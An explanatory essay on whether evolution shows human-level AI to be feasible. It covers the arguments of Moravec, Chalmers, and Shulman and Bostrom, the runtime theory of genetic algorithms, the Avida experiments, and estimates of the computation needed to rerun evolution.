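# Genetic algorithms as a path to artificial general intelligence: the argument from evolution and the survivorship-bias objection

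## The argument from evolution and its two versions

Biological evolution, a process with no plan or understanding, produced human intelligence. Some philosophers and computer scientists take this as evidence that people can build machines with the same abilities, perhaps fairly soon. This is the evolutionary argument for human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

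Some supporters go further and propose rerunning evolution on a computer. Their usual tool is the genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, varies them, scores each one with a test called the fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the best. Genetic algorithms are one kind of evolutionary search, which includes every method that improves candidates by variation and selection. Natural selection is a loop of this general kind, and it led to the human brain. These supporters think a big enough computer running a similar loop might produce something comparable.

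The main objection is a form of survivorship bias. Anyone able to ask how intelligence arose will find that it arose on their own planet, however improbable that was. The argument from evolution has two versions that are easy to confuse, and the strength of the objection depends on which one is meant.

### Flying machines and thinking machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, made the argument by comparison with flight in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and people overtook them within a few decades of building one. He thought animal brains gave the same kind of evidence about intelligence. Evolution had produced intelligence more than once, with limited time and materials, and he argued that this should give people "great confidence that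 we can achieve the same in short order".

His second lesson from flight was about power. Early aircraft struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Moravec estimated that the computers of the day fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of about a million, and he thought electronics could close the gap in a decade. His essay is mostly a plea for faster machines, and he uses evolution to make the rest of the problem look manageable.

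In the 1978 version of a second essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec softened the timing from "in short order" to a time span like that of other technological accomplishments. He also spelled out a step that the earlier essay had left implicit. If a device is too difficult for our technology to build, he wrote, we should not expect to find it in the living world either, so designing something as good as an evolved thing cannot be impossibly difficult. Most of the later dispute is about that inference. Moravec (1998) added that the information-handling capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution.

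That figure is about hardware, and some readers doubted from the start that hardware was the obstacle. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, an unsigned note of May 1976 in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that the field's existing ideas might not yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. It also suggests that the computers of 1976 could already reach human level if somebody programmed them well enough.

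The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a form that is easier to inspect. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, was mainly interested in whether intelligent machines would go on to design still more intelligent ones, and he needed a reason to think that there would be human-level AI in the first place. He offered two. One was that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain in detail. The other was the evolutionary argument, in three lines:

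- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A "defeater" is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. "Before long" means within centuries, a much milder claim than Moravec's. Chalmers himself thought human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not. The argument for the second line is that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the job much faster.

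Chalmers saw that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution had supernatural help, that its history was too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. To deal with these objections, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck has to reject the first premise. This works well enough for divine help but less well for luck, because a lucky accident is still mechanical. A person can agree that evolution produced us by ordinary physical causes and still think that it would almost never do so again.

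### An older idea: breeding the program

The proposal to breed an intelligent program is older than Moravec's essay, and the comparison with flight does not require it. In a 1948 paper published after his death, Turing described intellectual activity as consisting mainly of various kinds of search. One kind he listed was a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion.

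By 1950 Alan Turing had turned this idea into a rough procedure. He suggested writing a simple "child machine" and educating it, rather than writing a program that thinks like an adult. The first attempt would surely be poor, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of the kind of mutation that would fix it. Sixty years later Chalmers relied on much the same thought. But Turing used evolution as a model for his method and did not offer it as evidence that the method would succeed.

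In the 1960s the American engineer Lawrence Fogel tried a version of this on computers and called it simulated evolution. He evolved finite-state machines, which are simple programs that move between a fixed set of internal states as they read symbols. His program made random changes to the machines and kept the ones that best predicted the next symbol in a sequence. Fogel regarded prediction as a basic ingredient of intelligent behaviour and hoped to build on it.

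### Two arguments with a common root

By the time philosophers took an interest, there was an argument that evolution shows the problem can be solved, and a separate proposal to solve it by evolving programs. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates the two and states the premises of each. The premises of both are numbered below in a single sequence.

Their "argument from problem difficulty" goes from what evolution did to what engineers can do, by whatever method the engineers like:

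- Premise 1: Evolution produced human intelligence.
- Premise 2: If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it was "non-hard" for evolution.
- Premise 3: If it was non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- Premise 4: If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
- Conclusion: Engineers will build human-level AI before long.

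The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" keeps premises 1 and 2 and drops the other two. In their place it has a claim about computers:

- Premise 5: Before long, people will have computers fast enough to run genetic algorithms that repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as went into producing human intelligence.
- Conclusion: Before long, people will be able to get results comparable to some of evolution's by running genetic algorithms, and these results will include systems with human-level intelligence.

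Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. Both arguments depend on premise 2, so a successful attack on it damages both. The two arguments differ in premises 3 and 5.

Premise 3 is a claim about engineers, and accepting it means believing that AI researchers are good enough to solve, in reasonable time, the sort of problem that evolution can solve without freakish luck. The evidence for that has to come from outside biology, for instance from the record of AI research. But in 2010 Chalmers conceded that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that one method after another had gone from bold predictions to disappointment. A supporter who simply assumes premise 3 takes for granted much of what the argument was meant to show.

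Too much confidence in engineers causes trouble as well. Suppose that someone expects AI researchers to find such clever tricks that they will crack even problems which blind evolution would almost never solve. Then, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, that person has no use for evolution as a premise. It would not matter to them whether intelligence evolves on every planet or on one in a trillion, since the engineers will manage either way. The argument from problem difficulty can therefore only move people in the middle, who trust engineers to do what evolution could do reliably and are unsure whether engineers can do much more. (That probably describes a lot of people, so this is less of a criticism than it may sound.)

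Premise 5 requires less of the engineers, who only need to set up a search and pay for the electricity, while selection produces the design. But the argument now depends on how much computation the search would take. Estimates of this use three terms. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and is the unit for total computation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine carries out each second, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^17 is two orders of magnitude larger than 10^15.

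Shulman and Bostrom could not find an estimate that would establish premise 5, and they say that without one a supporter has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty. This weakens the case, because that argument rests on intuitions about how clever engineers are instead of a claim that somebody could in principle check with arithmetic.

### What "non-hard" means

Everything so far leans on the odd word in premise 2. Shulman and Bostrom explain it by describing two ways the world might be.

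In the first scenario, Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence and they are easy to discover. A smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no such path leads to them. Evolution finds one only by extraordinary luck, on just 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

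Each description has two parts. The first is frequency, meaning how many living planets end up with intelligence. The second is the fitness landscape, meaning the pattern of scores over all possible candidates, which determines whether small improvements lead step by step to the goal or the goal stands alone with nothing useful around it. The two usually go together, but they don't have to. If most living planets suffered too many meteor strikes for large brains to develop, intelligence would be rare in the universe, but this would not be a problem for a programmer. Engineers care about the landscape. Frequency matters to the argument because it is the closest thing to evidence about the landscape that evolution could supply, but we have a sample of only one planet.

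The two scenarios are also extremes, with many possibilities between them. Suppose that intelligence evolved on one living planet in a million. Replaying evolution to produce it would then require simulating, on average, about a million planets' worth of selection, where premise 5 assumes one. That would increase the required computation by six orders of magnitude, which is a lot, but far less than a thousand orders of magnitude. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore depends on premise 2, because the history of life on Earth shows only how much selection one successful run took, and this is a fair guide to the computation needed only if runs succeed reasonably often.

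Chalmers's version had a gap. He had counted extraordinary luck among the reasons for denying that evolution produced intelligence "nonmiraculously", and then judged that denial implausible. Shulman and Bostrom moved luck into premise 2, which can be rejected without appealing to miracles. Chalmers accepted this point. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to the commentators on his article, he still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but he gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

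### Possible, soon, and by evolution

People draw at least three different conclusions from the evolution of intelligence, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

The weakest conclusion is that human-level AI is possible, and premise 1 is very nearly enough to establish it. If ordinary physical processes produced a thinking brain even once, then matter can be arranged so as to think, however lucky the process was. One must also assume that a machine could do what the brain does. Chalmers makes this easier to accept by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, which leaves aside whether the machine would be conscious. Moravec's birds and bats are excellent evidence for this kind of conclusion.

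Premises 2 to 5 are meant to support the second conclusion, that human-level AI is feasible soon. "Soon" here ranges from the roughly ten years Moravec hoped for to the centuries Chalmers allowed. Moravec went from the first conclusion to the second in a single sentence, and the comparison with flight makes the step seem smaller than it is. Birds existed throughout human history, but for nearly all of that time their example did not help anyone to fly.

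Neither argument establishes the last conclusion, that genetic algorithms are the way to reach artificial general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that our having evolved implies that genetic algorithms are one way to produce intelligence, but it does not follow that they are the only way or the easiest. Chalmers listed artificial evolution alongside brain simulation, machine learning and direct programming, and he thought only direct programming was unlikely to succeed. He points out in his reply that artificial evolution need not copy the history of life. It only has to resemble that history in the respects that matter, and may reach intelligence by a quite different path. There is a related point about Moravec's remarks on nerve cells in the earlier note in McCarthy's files: engineers can use some designs that evolution could never have reached, so the fact that all complex animals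 use neurons does not show that a thinking machine must.

An imagined sceptic in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to make birds, and that engineers may likewise have to build a large population of flying machines, let them crash, adjust the blueprints and build the next generation. The Wright brothers did go through many gliders and wing shapes, but they tested the wings in a wind tunnel and worked out why some lifted better than others. They flew a powered aeroplane within about five years of starting.

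## How a genetic algorithm searches, and what makes a problem hard for it

Under premise 5, a genetic algorithm does the design work, so success depends on what the algorithm can find and how many candidates it must try. The programmer supplies the fitness function and an encoding, which is a way of writing any candidate solution as a string of symbols. For an aircraft wing, the string might list a few lengths and angles, and the fitness score might come from a simulation of the airflow. The rest of the algorithm is a loop that works the same way for every problem.

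### One generation by hand

Suppose each candidate is a string of eight bits and its score is the number of 1s in it. The best string is obviously 11111111, but the program works only from the scores. It starts with four random strings:

- A: 01100101, score 4
- B: 11010010, score 4
- C: 00101000, score 2
- D: 10111010, score 5

Selection comes first. A common method is to draw two strings at random, make the higher-scoring one a parent, and repeat until there are enough parents. Say this produces two pairs of parents, D with A and D with B, so C leaves no offspring.

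Next comes crossover. The program cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the tails. Here it cuts D and A after the fifth bit, and D and B after the second. Then comes mutation, which flips each bit with a small probability, in this case one in eight. Suppose that it flips one bit in the first child and one in the last:

| Parents | After crossover | After mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
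| D and A | 10111101 | 11111101 | 7 |
| D and A | 01100010 | 01100010 | 3 |
| D and B | 11111010 | 11111010 | 6 |
| D and B | 10010010 | 10000010 | 2 |

In the last step, replacement, the four children take the place of the four original strings, and the loop starts again. Many programs also carry the best parent over unchanged, so that a good solution is not lost by chance.

The best score has risen from 5 to 7 and the average from 3.75 to 4.5. The whole gain in the average came from selection, which used D twice and C not at all. The two mutations cancelled out, and crossover didn't change the average, because each couple had nine 1s between them and so did their children. But crossover did spread the scores out, from 5 and 4 to 6 and 3. This gives the next round of selection a wider range of scores to choose from, which matters a good deal for how fast a population can improve.

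### The same search on three landscapes

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how long the simplest program of this kind, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, takes. In each trial, it makes one child by copying its single parent and flipping each of the copy's n bits with probability 1/n. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. A string of 100 bits has 2^100 possible values, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

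On the first landscape, every correct bit earns a point. If s bits are still wrong, the chance that a trial fixes a particular one and changes nothing else is slightly more than 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. Fixing any of the s wrong bits is progress, so the chance of progress is at least s/(e·n), and the average wait is at most e·n/s trials. Adding up the waits as s falls to 1 gives roughly e·n·ln n, or 1,250 trials. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) has a short proof that bounds the progress per trial in this way. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070, mainly because the rough sum leaves out trials that flip several bits and still raise the score. The last wrong bit alone takes about 270 trials. Even so, no landscape with a single best string is easier for this algorithm, according to *Theoretical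 Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017).

The second landscape has a gap. The score climbs as before until only five bits are wrong, but every string closer to the goal scores worse, except the goal itself. The search reaches the edge of the gap in several hundred trials and stops there, since the program rejects any child that fixes only some of the five. To get further, a single trial has to flip all five and nothing else. The chance of that is about 1/(e·n^5), so it takes about e·n^5 trials on average, or 3 × 10^10. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) confirms the growth rate, which is n raised to the number of bits that must change together. Each further bit in the gap makes the search about a hundred times longer.

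On the third landscape, only the complete answer scores. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites a proof from 1999 that the expected time is 2^n/(1 − 1/e), about 2 × 10^30 trials here. This is slower than guessing at random, because in more than a third of the trials mutation flips nothing and the program tests the same string again.

| Landscape (100 bits) | Expected trials | Time at a million trials per second |
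|---|---|---|
| Every correct bit scores | about 1,000 | a thousandth of a second |
| Five bits must change together | about 3 × 10^10 | seven or eight hours |
| Only the complete answer scores | about 2 × 10^30 | about 6 × 10^16 years |

Every row uses the same string, program and computer. Shulman and Bostrom's Non-hard Intelligence resembles the first row, and their Hard Intelligence resembles the third.

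Better algorithms can improve on the middle row. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) proposes a mutation rule that usually flips few bits but occasionally flips many. When eight bits had to change together, this rule was at least 2,000 times faster than the standard one at every string length tested, from 20 bits to 150. Crossover can also help. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) mentions a hybrid program that combines strings by majority vote and crosses the gap in time proportional to n. Voting works because different strings get stuck with different bits wrong, so most of them have any given bit right. With mutation alone, the time still grows as n^k for a gap of k bits, whatever the number of parents and children, according to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020).

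The people who devised these improvements knew the shape of the gap, though, and nobody knows what the fitness landscape around intelligence looks like. The problem in the third row has no such remedy, because when nearly every score is the same, even a cleverer method can't use the scores to guide its search.

### Stepping stones in Avida

These landscapes are artificial, and one might wonder whether anything so clear-cut happens when programs evolve in a less tidy setting. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested this with Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for processor time. (Richard Lenski also started a long-running experiment on the evolution of bacteria.)

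Each population began as 3,600 copies of a program with 50 instructions that could copy itself and do nothing else. A program got more processor time, and so reproduced faster, if it performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The reward rose with difficulty, from doubling a program's speed for the easiest functions to multiplying it by 32 for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the easiest of the nine functions. A run lasted about 16,000 generations, counting a generation as the time the ancestor took to copy itself.

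| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the bottom row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million in the top row. They tested more because their genomes tended to stay small and their generations short. Both numbers are tiny next to the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions. In the middle row, some populations evolved EQU whichever one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, so EQU did not depend on any particular stepping stone.

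Lenski and colleagues could also trace every ancestor of a successful program. In the population they followed most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of these also served simpler functions. The change just before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simple functions and cut fitness by more than half. But when the researchers reversed that change in the program that first performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it. They found the same pattern in three of the 23 successful populations. The one-parent algorithm above would have rejected such a change immediately, whereas a population can keep a few poor performers alive long enough for one of them to produce offspring with a beneficial mutation.

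Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that rewarding the simpler functions had rigged the experiment. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that the bottom row shows what happens without them. That is a fair defence of a claim about how complex features evolve. It is less help to someone who wants to evolve intelligence, because here the researchers chose the intermediate steps themselves and doubled the reward at each level of difficulty. Premise 2 asserts that a comparable series of steps leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and the Avida results cannot settle whether it does. Even with all the simpler functions rewarded, more than half of the populations did not evolve EQU in the time allowed.

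### How much selection can write into a genome

Even on a good landscape, there is a limit to how fast selection can work, because it improves a population by discarding candidates, and each round of discarding provides a limited amount of information. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have 16 children. If the population is to stay the same size, 14 of the 16 must die or fail to breed. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so going from 16 to 2, which takes three halvings, provides three bits.

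*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a general version of this limit that Worden first derived in 1995. If couples have N offspring on average, the useful design information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour can grow in the long run by no more than about log2(N/2) bits per generation. With four children per couple, the limit is one bit per generation, so the human line could have gained about 12 kilobytes over the roughly 100,000 generations of the past two million years. Worden concludes that the new design information in the human brain must be very small compared with what the mammalian brain already contained.

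The physicist David MacKay got a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, and its fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. With mutation alone, the population gains about one bit per generation, much as Worden says. With recombination, biology's version of crossover, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that is up to 10,000 bits.

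The reason is the spread of scores in the worked example. If the bits start out random, the number of good bits per individual has a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 × √G. Without recombination, the survivors are soon near-copies of a few successful ancestors, so the spread shrinks and further progress requires new mutations. Recombination keeps combining good bits from different parents in new ways, so scores in the next generation are still widely spread and selection can raise the average again.

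Worden replies that fitness in real organisms is not a sum like this. It is at the very least a product of many factors, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works. This objection to MacKay's model is partly right. Survival in the model depends only on how individuals rank, and multiplying positive factors gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so multiplication alone is not a problem for the model. The problem arises when a factor can be zero, so that a part is worthless until the other parts are there. Worden thinks that eyes and brains are like this.

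MacKay's fast rate applies to the landscape where every correct bit adds to the score, and Worden objects that real landscapes have gaps. Worden's own limit is also open to dispute, since he accepts that his 1995 derivation was not a rigorous proof. MacKay counted good bits in the genome, while Worden counted information expressed in the body and behaviour. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, have since proved a general bound on the rate per generation, using a measure of information that covers the make-up of the population, the DNA sequence and the body.

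### Finding a function that is not there yet

MacKay assumed that every correct letter helps. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) assumes nearly the opposite, that a new biological function brings no benefit until a sequence is fairly close to the ideal one for that function. It considers a gene of L letters, each one of DNA's four. The target is the ideal sequence plus every sequence that differs from it in at most a given fraction of positions. Outside the target, the fitness landscape is flat, so the population drifts at random.

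Two random DNA sequences differ in three quarters of their letters on average. Drift pulls a sequence towards that distance from the target because most sequences are there. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this creates a sharp threshold in the expected time to find the target region. If the region extends as far as the typical distance, the expected time is polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the sequence length L. If the region is any narrower, the expected time is exponential, so each added letter multiplies it by a constant factor. A search that takes exponential time would in effect never finish for an average bacterial gene, which has 1,000 letters.

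Starting a few mutations away from the target still leaves the expected time exponential, because most searches drift away from it and do not return. Running many independent searches from far away also fails unless the number of searches is exponential. Recombination reduces the time by at most a factor proportional to L, and even a thousandfold reduction makes little difference to an exponential time.

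Yet evolution did produce new genes, and Chatterjee and colleagues propose a "regeneration process" to explain how. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the spare copy can change without harming the organism. If this keeps producing sequences only a few mutations away from a useful new function, each copy is a new attempt to reach it. Nearly all the attempts fail, but the number needed is polynomial in the gene's length L, even if selection doesn't favor any of the intermediate steps. For a target three mutations away in a gene of 1,000 letters, the chance that the first three random mutations are the right ones is 6/3,000^3, or about one in 4.5 billion, and a test tube can hold that many bacteria.

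How far this result applies to evolution in general depends on the assumption that the landscape is flat. Chatterjee and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that selection cannot act on a function too weak to have any effect, and that minor peaks trap a population before it reaches a higher one. They also extend the sharp boundary to one kind of sloping landscape. But their theorems concern the discovery of a new function, and much of evolution consists of improving old ones. Their result does rule out the picture of evolution as a long random walk that eventually stumbled on each complicated feature. Evolution needed a supply of working parts close to the next useful feature, and it had to be able to start again from them many times. The successful programs in Avida similarly built EQU largely from instructions that were already doing other work.

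### Scores and gradients

Developers train nearly all of today's neural networks by a different method, gradient descent, which computes how each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) affects the error, then adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. The method works backwards from the error through every step that led to it. This gives the effect of every parameter at once, and takes a few times as much computation as running the network forwards.

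A program that receives only scores needs much more computation to get the same information. With N parameters, the most direct way to find the slopes is to change each parameter slightly in turn and measure the score, which takes N + 1 evaluations. Changing all the parameters at random, as mutation does, doesn't avoid this, because a random direction in N dimensions is nearly at right angles to the steepest one, and the slope along it is typically smaller by a factor of √N.

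On a smooth, bowl-shaped landscape with steepest slope g and curvature h, a step of length r straight downhill reduces the error by g·r − h·r²/2. This is largest at r = g/h, where the gain is g²/(2h). For a typical random step that happens to go downhill, the slope is g/√N, where N is the number of parameters, so the best possible gain falls to g²/(2hN). It therefore takes roughly N successful mutations to match one step of gradient descent, or about a million for a model with a million parameters, not counting the half of all mutations that go uphill.

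Counting bits gives a similar result. Learning whether a child is better or worse than its parent supplies at most one bit of information, so a search that uses only such comparisons needs at least N of them to settle N yes-or-no choices. Breeding more children per generation does not help much, because picking the best of 1,000 supplies at most ten bits and takes 1,000 evaluations, although a programmer with enough computers can run them in parallel.

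The relevant N can be smaller than the number of parameters. If a network has a million parameters but its score depends on only a thousand combinations of them, random changes in all the other directions don't affect the score, and the computation the search needs depends on the thousand. This helps explain why evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search over lists of numbers, have worked on some large networks.

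For some problems, scores are also the only information available. Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly as the parameters change, and a calculation that the programmer can trace from start to finish. Inserting an instruction into an Avida program or adding a layer to a network is not a smooth change, and a test flight gives a result but no formula to differentiate. Natural selection has also had only scores to work with, since nothing in biology traces an animal's death back to the letters of DNA that contributed to it. Gradient descent does that kind of tracing automatically, for every parameter at every step, whereas Turing had relied on an experimenter to do it.

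Gradients have this advantage only where there is a slope to follow. On the landscape where only the complete answer scores, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. At the edge of a gap, it points away from the goal. If the route to human-level intelligence is mostly smooth, engineers using gradients might need far fewer trials than evolution did, and a count of evolution's trials would overstate the difficulty. Gradients would help much less if the hard part was crossing a few wide gaps.

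## How much computation it would take to rerun evolution

The computation needed for an evolutionary search is the number of trials multiplied by the computation needed to score one candidate. Scoring was trivial in the eight-bit example, where the program only had to count 1s. But a candidate for human-level intelligence has a simulated brain that must develop, learn and act for a while before any test can show whether it is better than its parent's, so nearly all the computation goes into running brains. The main estimates of what a rerun would take therefore count neurons rather than creatures. Premise 5, the prediction that people will soon have computers fast enough to repeat the selection that led to us, depends on these estimates.

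### From insects to operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom count only animals with nervous systems, which have existed for less than a billion years. They leave out the roughly 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today because much of the selection on such life went into the chemistry of the cell, which a computer running on mains electricity does not need. Most of these animals' neurons belong to insects, of which there are about 10^19. Many small species have a few thousand neurons each, and a honeybee has nearly a million. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately err on the high side and give every insect the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10^24. They then multiply by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Our own ancestors hardly affect the total, since there were fewer than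 10^7 humans before agriculture, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron for one second depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million, and a model that divides the cell into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. A model that lumps neurons together into larger units takes 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple one. Shulman and Bostrom also want to fit a billion years of evolution into one year of running time, which multiplies every figure by 10^9.

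| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year rerun | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons lumped together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

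The top of this range matches the 10^44 FLOP/s that Shulman and Bostrom print, but the bottom does not. They give 10^31 FLOP/s, while their own inputs multiply out to 10^34. To get 10^31 from 10^25 neurons, each neuron would have to make do with one operation every 17 minutes. (Perhaps they took off the three orders of magnitude for the lumped models twice.)

The slip affects one of their conclusions. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. They say that even another century at this rate would not close the gap. But the printed figure of 10^31 is 15 orders of magnitude above 10^16, so a century would be just about enough. Reaching the corrected figure would take 120 years, and reaching the top of the range would take nearly 190. Spending more money would only partly close the gap. *Superintelligence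 reading group 3 AI and uploads* puts ten thousand very large supercomputers running together at about 10^20 FLOP/s, which would shorten the wait by 27 years.

### Counting worms instead

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a simpler estimate. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from human-level AI, but Cotra treats the two as roughly equivalent when using evolution to make the estimate.

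Cotra estimates the computation by multiplying the time since neurons first evolved by the rate at which animals' nervous systems compute. The first animals with neurons lived some 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra bases the rate on nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil and water almost everywhere. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. Cotra allows 10^4 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per worm, a little over one operation per synapse per second. For 10^21 worms, that comes to 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

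Cotra uses nematodes to estimate how much computation the evolution of human intelligence took, because the smallest nervous systems, taken together, do about as much computation as the largest. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the figure for nematodes. But there have been billions of humans only very recently, whereas nematodes have probably been abundant all along.

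Cotra's result is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but this is partly luck. Shulman and Bostrom assume more neurons, which partly offsets Cotra's higher allowance for computation per neuron. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra is allowing roughly 33 FLOP/s for each. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would need about 10^43 FLOP over a billion years.

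Cotra used 10^41 FLOP mainly as a soft upper bound on the computation needed for transformative AI, not as a likely estimate. It was one of six comparisons with biology, and Cotra gave it a weight of about 10 percent. Another 80 percent went to comparisons that implied less computation, and the last 10 percent to the possibility that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little with the methods of 2020. Cotra thought a reasonable person might raise that last figure to 25 percent, but could not see how anyone would defend 50 percent.

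Cotra also acknowledges that the estimate is rough. Engineers could clearly improve on natural selection in some ways, which would lower the figure. But the estimate leaves out any computation that took place before true neurons evolved, and for very simple animals, simulating DNA might take more computation than simulating nerves. Cotra assumed that these corrections roughly cancel and left the estimate unchanged, calling this "an easy fudge".

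### What sunlight allows

The amount of energy available also puts a bound on the figure. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, describes a calculation of this kind by the researcher Ege Erdil. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, says that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which rises in proportion to temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, the minimum is 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year of sunlight has enough energy for about 10^47 erasures.

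Erdil then reduces this in four steps:

- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (two or three orders of magnitude).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum (four or five).
- Most of the sunlight does nothing for evolution (two or three).
- The Earth's surface is at 300 kelvin and not 3 (two).

The reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Only part of this figure, which people call a bound, comes from physics. The rest comes from guesses about how efficient life is and how much of the sunlight it uses. Dropping those guesses, while keeping the correction for temperature and 100 erasures per FLOP, raises the ceiling to about 10^52 FLOP.

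Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound by replacing the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human. They reason that the average joule reaching the Earth surely produces less computation than a joule inside a person, so converting all the energy at the human rate should still overestimate the total. They get 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of the brain and 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole body, both a little below Cotra's figure.

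These numbers are hard to reproduce. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the total should be about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than a million times what Ahuja and Schmidt report. They do not explain the difference in their written draft. A further discount could account for it, and a large one would be reasonable, since plants capture well under one percent of sunlight and very little of that energy reaches a brain. But the result would then depend on the share assigned to brains, and would no longer be a bound that follows from the energy supply. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft, and their agreement with Cotra is probably weak support.

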